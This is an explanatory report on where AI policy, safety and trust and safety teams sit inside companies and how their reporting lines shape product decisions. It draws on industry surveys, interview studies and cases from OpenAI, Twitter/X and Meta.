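# Where AI policy and safety offices sit inside companies, and how reporting lines affect their influence on products

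## What is an AI policy office, and where can it sit?

An AI policy office is any team that sets rules for its company's AI products or advises on their risks. These teams have many names and sit in different places, such as directly under the chief executive, in the product organisation or in the legal department. People who do this work commonly think the placement matters because it affects whose goals the team serves and who can overrule it.

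A recent dispute at OpenAI involved one such team. In October 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults, and Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, told colleagues that she opposed it. OpenAI later fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she calls false, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Thubron reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that by late March 2026 OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely and was refocusing on other products. It is hard to tell from outside the company how much her objection mattered.

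### What the different teams do

Beiermeister's team wrote rules and safeguards for the use of OpenAI's products. Other people at OpenAI also do "policy" work, but they write for governments. Using the same word for both causes much confusion, so the two functions need to be distinguished.

Product policy is the work of writing the rules on what a product may do and what its users may do with it. Social platforms call this content policy. *Key Functions and Roles*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses the term more narrowly. There, a product policy team is usually a part of content policy that adapts the general rules to one product, for example by setting a stricter line on nudity in advertisements. The rules tend to exist in two versions, a general one for the public and a more detailed one that staff use for enforcement, according to the Atlantic Council's *Current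 State of Trust and Safety* (2023). Product managers and engineers also need the rules, since they have to build a product that follows them.

Those rules can be much stricter for one product than for another at the same company. Google Search removes results only in limited circumstances, because it aims to keep information open, while Google Ads has a long list of prohibited content. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* uses this example to explain why a company's products may need separate teams with different missions.

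Trust and safety is the wider function that writes and enforces rules against abuse of a product, so product policy often sits inside it. The Atlantic Council notes that the field has no single definition of it. In a mature company the core is a policy group and an enforcement group. According to TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, these groups work with trainers, data analysts, engineers who build the moderators' tools, and staff who answer police requests, though in a very small company the owner may do all of it. These teams mostly act on abuse by issuing warnings, removing content, blocking accounts, and building detection tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* gives a recent example from an AI developer, a set of measures that includes a tool for detecting abuse material and support for the investigators who pursue such cases.

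A responsible AI team reviews AI systems for fairness, safety and other harms, usually before launch. It typically produces an impact assessment, a structured set of questions about what a system does and whom it could hurt, which goes first to the manager who wants to launch the system. At AI developers, a safety team tests the models themselves for dangerous abilities or behaviour and builds safeguards. Whoever decides whether to release a model uses the team's test results. The two kinds of team overlap, but a responsible AI team might spend a week reviewing a tool that ranks job applicants, while a safety team might spend it testing whether a new model can help with a cyberattack.

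Public policy, which companies also call government affairs or global affairs, means dealing with governments, including lobbying. According to TSPA, public policy staff build relations with regulators and outside groups, run campaigns to shape political opinion about the platform, and advise colleagues on regional politics. OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda under "Global Affairs" with positions on model safety, young users, workforce transition and energy. Job titles do little to distinguish public policy from product policy. For example, TSPA lists "Public Policy Manager" as a typical role in both content policy and public policy.

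Lawyers respond to demands from regulators and courts and advise product teams on the legal risk in existing and planned products. Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own terms, and according to TSPA they also assess requests from law enforcement. Executives and regulators are the main readers of what these departments write. A lawyer can clear a feature as lawful while the product policy team still thinks it is a bad idea, and neither job description specifies whose view prevails.

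### One team or many

A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, who set its goals, budget, pay and promotions. It differs from a decision right, which is what the team may do about a product (be consulted, sign off, or block it). A team can report to a very senior manager and still have no right to block a product.

Before a company chooses a reporting line, it has usually decided whether to centralise its policy and safety work or disperse it. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* treats this as the first choice. In a centralised model, one team under one head does everything from writing the rules to enforcing them. In a dispersed model, specialists work throughout the business units and report to those units' heads.

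TSPA sees a centralised team as more consistent across products and easier to hold to account, since one person is responsible for all of its work. That person may also be included in high-level meetings. But colleagues may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new services. In a dispersed model, specialists are already part of those discussions and can more easily bring their knowledge to product design, but the units may become inconsistent. TSPA gives the example of a company where each service builds its own way for users to report abuse, and separate groups of reviewers, who never talk to each other, reach contradictory results. Specialists who report to a business head also have an incentive to go along when that head cares only about growth.

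So the warning can go unheard under both models. The central team may hold a firm view but learn of the product too late, and the specialist in the business unit, who learns of it early, has a reason to keep quiet.

TSPA writes that most large technology companies have chosen the centralised model, though hybrids exist. A company can divide a central team by job (policy, engineering, operations), by product, or by type of abuse, with one group for spam and another for child safety.

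*Technology and Trust and Safety*, published in 2024 by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on interviews that the consultancy Deloitte carried out with 26 trust and safety leaders at online companies. Of these leaders, 54% described a single centralised function. All the functions less than three years old were decentralised or spread over several groups, and DSIT infers that functions centralise as they mature. That may be right, but only about four companies had functions that new, and nobody followed a company over time. One interviewee at a decentralised platform blamed the structure for problems with accountability and with escalation, which means passing a disagreement up to a manager who can settle it.

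The functions covered in the same interviews ranged from 10 people to 40,000, and about two in five had 50 people or fewer. Those counts include outside contractors, mostly content moderators, and one large platform had three times as many contractors as employees. DSIT warns that the 26 interviews do not represent the sector.

### Places in the hierarchy

According to TSPA, the head of a centralised team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. TSPA says that reporting to the chief executive conventionally signals that the company treats the work as a major priority. It says that a team under the chief operating officer is close to the needs of the business, but that the team's concerns may lose out when they conflict with revenue. It also warns that a team under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have no direct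 influence on new products.

TSPA's warning about specialists who report to business heads is the closest it comes to assessing an office inside product. It does not assess offices under research or public policy, though it lists public policy, revenue and public relations among the competing interests that a reporting line may or may not shield a team from.

TSPA has no entry for a line to the board of directors either. It does discuss advisory boards, which are groups of senior managers or outsiders whom a company asks for input. Twitter formed an outside council of this kind in 2016. Such a body can be quite easy to override. OpenAI's council on wellbeing objected unanimously to adult mode in January 2026, after the company had told its members that it meant to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. A committee of directors is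 different because directors have legal authority over the chief executive.

All of this is the judgement of practitioners. TSPA cites no measurements for it, and its wording is suitably cautious. Experience alone also can't show whether a team that reports to the chief executive owes its influence to the reporting line or to the person, because chief executives who already care about safety are more likely to want the team to report to them. One vice president interviewed by DSIT had served under two chief executives, one engaged in the work and the other "not at all", and said that this made a big difference inside the company.

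Two surveys help show how common each place is, though both cover companies in general, not AI developers in particular. They ask about "AI governance", meaning a company's internal rules, roles and checks for AI. In most firms, this probably concerns AI that the firm uses more than AI that it sells. The first survey, reported in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), is from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and Credo AI, a company that sells governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered it in spring 2024. For the second, the security research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search put AI questions to 514 chief information security officers. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives the results.

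The table lists TSPA's judgements alongside what these sources document. The IAPP percentages show the share of organisations whose most senior AI governance person reports to each executive.

| The office sits under | Trade-off, according to TSPA | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Signals that the work is a major priority | 17% (IAPP) |
| Chief operating officer | Close to business needs; may lose to revenue | 4% (IAPP) |
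| Product or business-unit head | Expertise reaches design; incentive to follow growth | Chief product officer 2% (IAPP); IBM has compliance specialists in its business units, beside a central office |
| Research or technology head | None stated | Chief technology officer 6%, chief information officer 14% (IAPP); no figure for research |
| Legal chief | Focus on compliance; may not directly influence new products | 23% (IAPP); Randstad runs AI governance from its legal and data protection department |
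| Public policy | None stated; a competing interest | A small minority of DSIT's interviewees sat in government affairs |
| Board committee | None stated | 21% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a fully working committee on AI ethics or responsible AI (Hinton) |

A company can have a board committee, as in the last row, without any team reporting to it. Only two companies are named, because respondents to the surveys and DSIT's interviews are anonymous. Both companies described themselves to IAPP for its 2025 report, but neither description is as complete as an organisation chart.

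Randstad, a staffing company, has no independent AI governance function. In 2018, its lawyers and data protection staff were the first to notice that more advanced analytics and machine learning might raise legal problems, and they brought in the IT department. A working group now handles daily business, and a steering committee makes the main decisions. IBM gave AI governance to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office's core team works with specialists in the business units, and a separate AI Ethics Board governs policy. IBM does not say in the case study who the head of the office reports to.

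In both companies, an existing department took on the work. IAPP observes more generally that privacy and legal departments often built the programme and then became responsible for it, so many companies probably never deliberately chose their arrangement.

### What the surveys add

IAPP also asked which department leads. Privacy and "legal and compliance" came first with 22% each, then IT with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6% and security with 5%. Very few organisations had a stand-alone department.

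The reporting line largely follows the department that leads. Where legal and compliance leads, the most senior person reports to the general counsel in 56% of organisations. Where IT leads, that person reports to the chief information officer in 43%. Where product development leads, 31% report to the chief executive and 23% to the chief product officer, but these percentages appear to come from only thirteen organisations, too few to support a claim about how product-led offices work.

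When asked what made AI governance hard to deliver, 35% of respondents named a lack of representation at senior levels of the organisation, while only 10% named a lack of support from the board. Boards may therefore approve of the work even where nobody senior argues for it day to day.

IAPP also recommends which teams should lead the work, based on respondents' confidence that their organisation could comply with the European Union's AI Act. Of all respondents, 52% felt somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led, so IAPP concludes that the first two are better candidates. This is weak evidence, because nobody checked whether the confident organisations complied. Companies that gave the work to ethics and compliance were also much larger, with an average of 43,460 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample,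 and organisations with IT in charge were less likely to use AI at all. Differences in size and experience with AI could explain much of the gap in confidence.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Ashley Casovan, IAPP's managing director for AI governance, concedes in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals introduces "a little bias", and adds that no consistent model exists yet. The security chiefs in the IANS and Artico survey answered rather differently, partly because they had to name an accountable executive and not a department. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, they most often named themselves (26%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, they most often named the chief information officer (38%). At the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, but only 22% gave it, and 7% named the security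 chief.

Hinton reports that between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on company size, told the researchers that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. The share was in this range even at the largest companies, although 65% of them had already named a head of AI security.

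## How does a reporting line change a product decision?

A reporting line affects product decisions through factors such as how early an adviser hears about a product and which manager decides when the adviser and the product team disagree. Naming an executive responsible for AI doesn't by itself change any product. How much timing and decision authority matter depends on how far along the product is, because product teams make many important choices early and find them hard to undo.

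### From roadmap to release

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. This example is invented, but much of what happens in it comes from interviews with staff at real companies.

The tool starts as one line on a roadmap, the product team's list of what it plans to build over the coming months. At this stage, an adviser can still ask whether the company should build the tool, or whether the tool needs AI at all. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former staff in responsible AI. Several described a problem best solved by leaving AI out of the feature.

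The roadmap also sets the time and money available. If the plan for the ranking tool has no room for a review, the adviser will later have to ask the product manager for one as a favour. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, and found that product teams typically set goals for two weeks to three months at a time. Teams tend to repeatedly postpone any ethics work that those goals leave out or that takes longer.

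At the design stage, the team chooses which past hiring decisions to train the tool on, what the tool should predict and what recruiters will see. An adviser can still argue for different data, or for showing recruiters a shortlist without scores. These changes take little work because nobody has built anything yet. TSPA calls building in safety from this stage "safety by design." The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams came to them this early, since their suggestions could shape the product. Most described no formal review process at this stage, but a few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start and sent any product that counted as a "sensitive use" to a committee for approval.

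Once a trained model reaches testing, the adviser can measure whether it ranks women below equally qualified men, and can ask for a different cut-off or a filter on the results. Using new training data would mean repeating much of the work. Yet Ali and colleagues report that product teams often first consulted responsible AI staff at about this stage, and that a scramble before the launch date followed.

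Late consultation also affects what advisers ask for. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams nearly always think about responsible AI at the very end, so the participant focuses on fixes that are still possible then and spends less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. A company that counted how often product teams accepted advice could therefore overestimate its advisers' influence, because the advisers would already have dropped the requests they expected teams to reject.

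At launch review, the check a product must pass before release, the adviser mostly influences the conditions of release. The company might offer the ranking tool to a few customers first, or describe it as experimental. In the most developed processes that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results, and specific people approved each stage. Senior leaders sometimes read these documents closely enough to ask whether a team had chosen only its best data. Reviewers required essential fixes before release and let slower ones wait for a later version.

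Stopping a launch altogether was harder. One applied scientist, who had three months to work on a high-priority product before it shipped, recalled the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

After release, the adviser can still ask the company to restrict, repair or withdraw the tool, but by then customers depend on it. Companies often choose a quick patch that leaves the underlying fault in place. One company in the same study added a list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. But a scandal can reverse the usual decline in influence. During a crisis, product teams gave ethics staff much more freedom to make changes, and some of those emergency projects became permanent. Staff who worked on generative AI at different companies said their colleagues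 had known before release about problems that later dominated the news.

Later changes to the ranking tool would mostly be small updates. Engineers commonly check an update with an A/B test, showing two versions to different users and comparing the results. Some ethics teams have added fairness measurements to the software that runs these tests, so engineers see them next to the business figures. These measurements cover far more updates than any committee could discuss, but nobody has to act on them. One participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

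### What the reporting line affects

A reporting line can affect when an adviser learns of a product plan. A manager above both the adviser and the product team can order the team to share its roadmap, while a manager above only the adviser has to ask. Being near the product team on the organisation chart is not enough, however. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams that belonged to product or engineering organisations but still relied on personal relationships to find out what other teams were planning. One product manager on such a team said that release dates were sometimes secret.

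Some product staff see no reason to seek advice from an ethics team. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny and limited to acquaintances, but it suggests that some teams are almost unknown to the people they are supposed to advise.

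*What the adviser can see.* The adviser needs the version of the ranking tool that customers will use in order to test it properly. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that product teams did not give the ethics staff a connection to a version that matched the live product, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the product's outputs. Documentation may not help, because a model's original developers have sometimes left and nobody understands the whole model. Product teams have little incentive to spend time explaining their systems to a reviewer, but a manager who sets the goals of both teams can give them one.

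*What the adviser may decide.* The differences between decision rights become clear when the adviser says no:

- If the product head only has to consult the adviser, the launch goes ahead, and overruling the adviser costs nothing.
- If the launch needs the adviser's sign-off, a refusal holds it up until the adviser agrees or a more senior manager overrules the refusal. That manager then has to take responsibility for the decision.
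- If the adviser can block the launch, nobody in the product organisation can overrule the refusal.

Some practitioners want the right to block products. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop on its early interview results, where several groups called for a veto that other considerations could not override. They wanted it at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors and board members. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and a veto held so widely would probably also stop some products that do little harm.

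Other practitioners think that product managers should decide. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their role as providing information and felt they lacked the background to judge the trade-offs. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought those teams should have the final say, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This argument is reasonable if product managers weigh the harm properly, but their goals may give them little reason to do so.

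The reporting line affects who settles a disagreement between an adviser and a product team. Each side escalates through its own managers until the two chains meet. If the adviser reports to the head of product, they meet at someone whose own goals include the launch. If the adviser reports to the chief legal officer, they usually meet at the chief executive, who is less tied to one product but has much less time, so the adviser can probably escalate only a few serious disagreements.

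Even a short reporting line to senior management doesn't help if nobody there will take up the case. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Without such support, disputes tend to end on the product team's terms. For example, Ahlawat and colleagues describe an ethics team that wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered the function a selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Another participant preferred lawyers as arbitrators, because a lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can override any executive who disagrees.

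Reporting lines can also affect product decisions by determining who sets pay and goals for product staff and advisers. A product manager whose promotion depends on monthly users has a reason to ignore harms that don't reduce that number, and an adviser whose bonus depends on the product head has a reason to object less. A trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Someone had once advised him that persuading the chief executive to adopt a single company-wide target for fairness "would have just changed everything". Some ethics teams agree joint targets with product teams, a more modest step that Ahlawat and colleagues recommend.

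An adviser without engineers has to ask for the product team's time to carry out every recommendation. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that ethics teams with their own engineers find it easier to persuade product teams, because they can do more of the work themselves and control their own schedule.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with an invented situation and numbers shows how timing and authority interact. A launch is worth 10 to the company and has an expected harm of 15. A fix that removes the harm costs 2 at the design stage and 8 after the build. The product head counts only half of the harm, 7.5, because the rest falls on users and other departments and doesn't affect the product head's goals.

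| Choice | Result for the product head | Result for someone who counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at design | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Fix after the build | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Launch without the fix | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 |

If the adviser raises the problem at design, the product head approves the fix, because fixing it gives 8 and launching without the fix gives 2.5. If the adviser raises it after the build, the product head refuses the fix, because fixing it then gives only 2. If no fix exists, the product head launches anyway. Someone who counts all the harm would approve the late fix, and would hold the launch if no fix existed.

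An adviser with early access can therefore get cheap fixes approved, even by people who don't care much about harm. Anyone who counts more than 2/15 of the harm (about 13%) will approve the fix at the design stage. After the build, only someone who counts more than 8/15 of it (about 53%) will. If nobody can fix the product, only a decision-maker who counts more than two thirds of the harm will hold the launch. An adviser who joins the design meetings but still reports to the same product head can therefore prevent a lot of harm and yet lose every argument about whether to launch.

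The same calculation shows how engineers and data affect the decision. If the adviser's engineers take on just over 0.5 of the late fix's cost of 8, the product head's share drops below 7.5, and they accept the fix. If poor data leads everyone to estimate the harm at 5 when it is really 15, even someone who counts all of the harm will refuse the late fix, because launching without it appears to give 5.

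A right to block at launch can also affect earlier behaviour. Suppose someone who counts all the harm controls the launch and will insist on the late fix. Then even a product head who counts none of it should ask for advice at design, because an early fix leaves 8 and a late one leaves 2. One company in *Minimum Viable Ethics* seems to have worked a little like this. Its product teams expected a responsible AI review before release, so they had to think about potential harms in advance.

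The example assumes that the fix works completely and that somebody could have spotted the problem at design, although some problems only appear in testing or use. It also assumes that fixes cost more the later they are made. Some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed told their companies that dealing with risks before launch is much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. That is plausible, but the practitioners were also trying to justify their own work, and the study did not measure the costs.

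Many problems never reach the person who decides, which is the most serious omission. The adviser may not know that the product exists, or a lower-level manager may settle the matter without passing it on. An adviser who knows about the problem may also keep quiet because raising it could damage a career.

### What responsible AI staff describe

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. They found participants through recommendations from earlier participants. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews, and some risked their promotion by investigating models that were about to launch.

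Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. Seniority also mattered. Several people said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered for the responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but found that more senior people made the decisions.

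Ali and colleagues focused on how raising concerns can harm the person who raises them. Besides the interviews, they spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They call their subjects "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who have to promote ethics by persuasion because they haven't been given authority. These people avoided loaded words such as "fairness", offered to help "make a better product", and looked for the most influential person on a team before presenting bad news.

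This approach depends on personal relationships, and frequent reorganisations broke them. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. The approach also puts individuals at risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often also the most committed to the work.

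By the time Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews, between February and July 2023, some companies had regular release procedures and shared testing tools, but ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. They could get fixes when they could point to a law, show that the product would improve, or take advantage of a public crisis. When a fairness fix involved no near-term legal risk and would clearly hurt the product, one product manager said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Participants also worried about whether their teams would survive, and several were laid off before or after the interviews.

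More recent research mostly agrees that companies give responsible AI work low priority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. It found that companies had created more specialised roles and formal procedures, especially since 2023, but more than 120 of the studies still reported that companies often put responsible AI work behind other AI development. Responsible AI staff worked to timetables and budgets set by product teams, and leaders resisted their advice when it would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject from inside a large company, but their employer has a stake in it.

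For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one technology organisation during 2023, as well as four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that getting project staff to engage with these at all was the bigger problem. They warn against generalising from one organisation, but their observation fits the interviews and suggests that better forms won't much help an adviser whom the product team can ignore.

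### What interviews cannot show

These studies are good evidence of how the work feels and how advice can fail, but poor evidence that a particular reporting line causes better or worse decisions. None of the three interview studies compared outcomes for similar products under different reporting lines. Ahlawat and colleagues also withheld each participant's employer to protect their identity, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

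The interviews also can't separate the effect of a reporting line from that of an executive who already cares about harm, since such an executive may bring advisers in early and give them engineers. Participants couldn't observe what would have happened under a different reporting line.

The choice of participants is also a problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with unusually good or bad stories may have been more willing to talk. Few product managers or executives took part, and they might say that they rejected some advice because it was wrong. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately left out legal and policy teams, so their results may not apply to the people who write usage rules.

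More interviews wouldn't solve this. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies covered older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. The shortage of measurements is one reason to look at banks and aviation, where reporting lines have a longer history.

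AI companies could collect better evidence themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update pushes a bias measurement past its threshold and the company approves the update anyway. A company that kept this count could compare it before and after its ethics team changed managers. Other things would probably change at the same time, but the company would at least know how often its product teams had overruled the warning.

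## What happens when the office reports to the chief executive?

An office that reports to the chief executive can take its concerns directly to the person who can stop a launch. Its head usually attends the same meetings as the heads of product and engineering, and can raise a concern while a product is still being planned. The office's head also has the same rank as the product heads, so they can't easily ignore the criticism. If the two sides disagree, the chief executive can settle the matter in one conversation, with no managers in between who might soften the warning or leave it out.

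A chief executive also has reasons to take harm more seriously than a product head does. The chief executive is responsible for every department that the harm affects, and has to deal with the lawsuits and the loss of advertisers. But a chief executive who badly wants growth may still, like the product head in the worked example, discount the harm enough to launch a product that nobody can fix.

Chief executives also have little time for any one product. Only the board can overrule them, so an adviser who loses an argument with the chief executive has almost no one else to appeal to. Twitter shows this in practice because the same office served under chief executives with very different views.

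### Twitter before Musk

Twitter's trust and safety team was two steps below the chief executive. Yoel Roth, who led it when Elon Musk bought the company, told Poynter (2023) that he reported to the chief legal officer, Vijaya Gadde. Gadde (2023) told Congress in *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde* that legal, trust and safety, public policy, corporate security and compliance reported to her. She was accountable to Jack Dorsey, who had returned as chief executive in 2015, and to the board.

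Gadde held a high rank and also had the final say on enforcing Twitter's rules, though Dorsey had it on product and strategy, according to Wagner (2020), in *Meet Twitter's top lawyer, who has the final word on blocking tweets*. She could not recall Dorsey ever weighing in on an individual enforcement decision. "I usually go to him and say, 'this is what's going to happen,'" she said.

If a Twitter moderator thought a prominent politician's post broke the rules, the trust and safety team had to agree before the post went to further review. About six employees from different parts of the company then reviewed it and made a recommendation to Gadde and to Del Harvey, the head of trust and safety at the time. Gadde normally made the final decision on whether to hide the post behind a warning.

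Dorsey sided with Gadde on at least two important occasions. Time calls her the architect of Twitter's 2019 ban on political advertising. On 6 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, she called Dorsey to tell him that Twitter had suspended Donald Trump's account. He hesitated over a permanent ban, but Gadde and other employees persuaded him within two days. Neither case was a dispute with a product head over a launch, though the advertising ban comes closer because Twitter stopped selling something that customers wanted to buy.

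Staff further down had a much harder time. In *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli*, Navaroli (2023) described how her safety policy team at Twitter tried to prevent violence before the Capitol attack. After Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by" in a debate, the team wrote a policy against such coded incitement, but managers would not approve it. At a meeting on 5 January, a colleague asked the managers whether someone would have to get shot before the team could remove such posts. The next morning, Navaroli warned Twitter's lawyers that leadership had hamstrung her team. She says that managers acted only two days later.

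Roth also lost arguments with his superiors. He told Poynter that he had wanted to ban Trump on 6 January, but they chose to restrict three posts and require Trump to delete them. In October 2020, they had taken stricter action than he wanted by blocking links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth (2023) told Congress that he had recommended only that Twitter's algorithms stop promoting the story, but in the Poynter interview he said that he had recommended no action. In both accounts, he opposed the block, which Twitter reversed within about a day.

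Gadde's good access to Dorsey did not help every specialist in her organisation. A warning from Navaroli's team still had to get past several managers, any of whom could reject it. To judge an office's influence with the chief executive, it also helps to know whose advice its head passes on.

### Twitter and X under Musk

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that day that Gadde was leaving, along with the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and the general counsel, Sean Edgett. Roth stayed and spent most of the next two weeks trying to work out whether he now reported to Musk. He told Poynter he was "pretty sure" that he did. Nobody could easily check who reported to whom, because Musk had told employees to turn off the company directory.

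Roth had probably moved one step closer to the top, and he could talk to Musk directly. In at least one conversation, about Roth's fear of violence around the elections in Brazil, Musk understood the risk and said he did not want Twitter to contribute to it. But Roth resigned after two weeks. By June 2023, he said, very few of his roughly 200 staff and only one member of his core team remained. He had left on bad terms and was probably exaggerating when he called the trust and safety programme "nonexistent", since X, as Musk renamed the company, still had people responsible for the work.

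Ella Irwin, a later head of trust and safety, resigned in June 2023. X then put the team under both Musk and the new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino (Dang, *X reorganizes trust and safety team under Musk, CEO Yaccarino*). Product and engineering reported to Musk, and all other departments to Yaccarino. She told employees that three leaders would oversee different parts of trust and safety.

Only Musk was above both the safety staff and the engineers. If the two groups disagreed about a feature, Yaccarino could argue for the safety team's position, but she had no authority over the people building the feature. Dividing the work among three leaders may also have made it less clear who should take a serious warning to the top.

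The dual arrangement was still in place in July 2024. Woo and Peterson (2024) noted in *X*, an organisation chart of the company, that the team was now called just "safety", because Musk had decided that "trust" was a euphemism for censorship. Yaccarino left in July 2025, and it is unclear who the team has reported to since. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, The Information reported in November 2025 that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

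This case is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of reporting to the chief executive. The reporting line became shorter in October 2022, and the office lost most of its staff and much of its influence. Musk changed many other things at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. But it does show that a short reporting line gives an office little protection from a chief executive who disagrees with its work.

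### Zuckerberg's personal rulings

Facebook's rule-writers shared a department with its lobbyists and had no separate reporting line to Mark Zuckerberg, but he could decide any case himself. In 2016, the hardest cases went to a group of at least five senior executives, and Zuckerberg got involved only "occasionally", according to Monika Bickert, the company's policy chief, in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016).

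In April 2019, Facebook was preparing to ban Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist who founded the website Infowars. Its rules would also have required moderators to remove other users' posts supporting him. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not consider Jones a hate figure and overruled his own experts. "Mark personally didn't like the punishment, so he changed the rules," a former policy employee said. Facebook banned Jones and his company but left up posts that praised them.

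Facebook also had to apply the exception to other extremist figures, and two former employees said the resulting changes delayed the removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers, some of whose members later took part in the Capitol attack. Facebook confirmed the intervention, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, said Zuckerberg had asked for "a more nuanced policy and enforcement strategy". The claim about the delay depends on the two former employees' accounts.

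A chief executive might have good reasons to want a narrower rule, because removing every post that praises a banned person restricts a lot of speech, and a policy team can be too strict. But by personally ruling on one famous case, the chief executive can force the staff to rewrite a general rule, and may not have time to think through the other cases it covers.

More recent evidence about AI products comes from a New Mexico court case, which in January 2026 made public some of Meta's internal messages about its companion chatbots. The state's attorney general argues that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which date mostly from early 2024, when Meta released the chatbots.

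Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the safety staff on one issue. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block this. In February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg also thought adults should not have romantic interactions with these characters. He also wanted to stop explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

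On other issues, Zuckerberg wanted fewer limits. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

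That exchange shows a practical advantage of reporting directly to the chief executive. The employee learned of Zuckerberg's decision from the product leaders on the other side of the argument. An adviser who reports to the chief executive can ask him what he decided and why, and check that he heard the objection.

Stone, again speaking for Meta, said that the attorney general had picked documents selectively. He argued that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The filing cites no message or memo by Zuckerberg himself, so the evidence of his views comes from colleagues' notes and messages. Those colleagues may have misunderstood him or used his name to end an argument.

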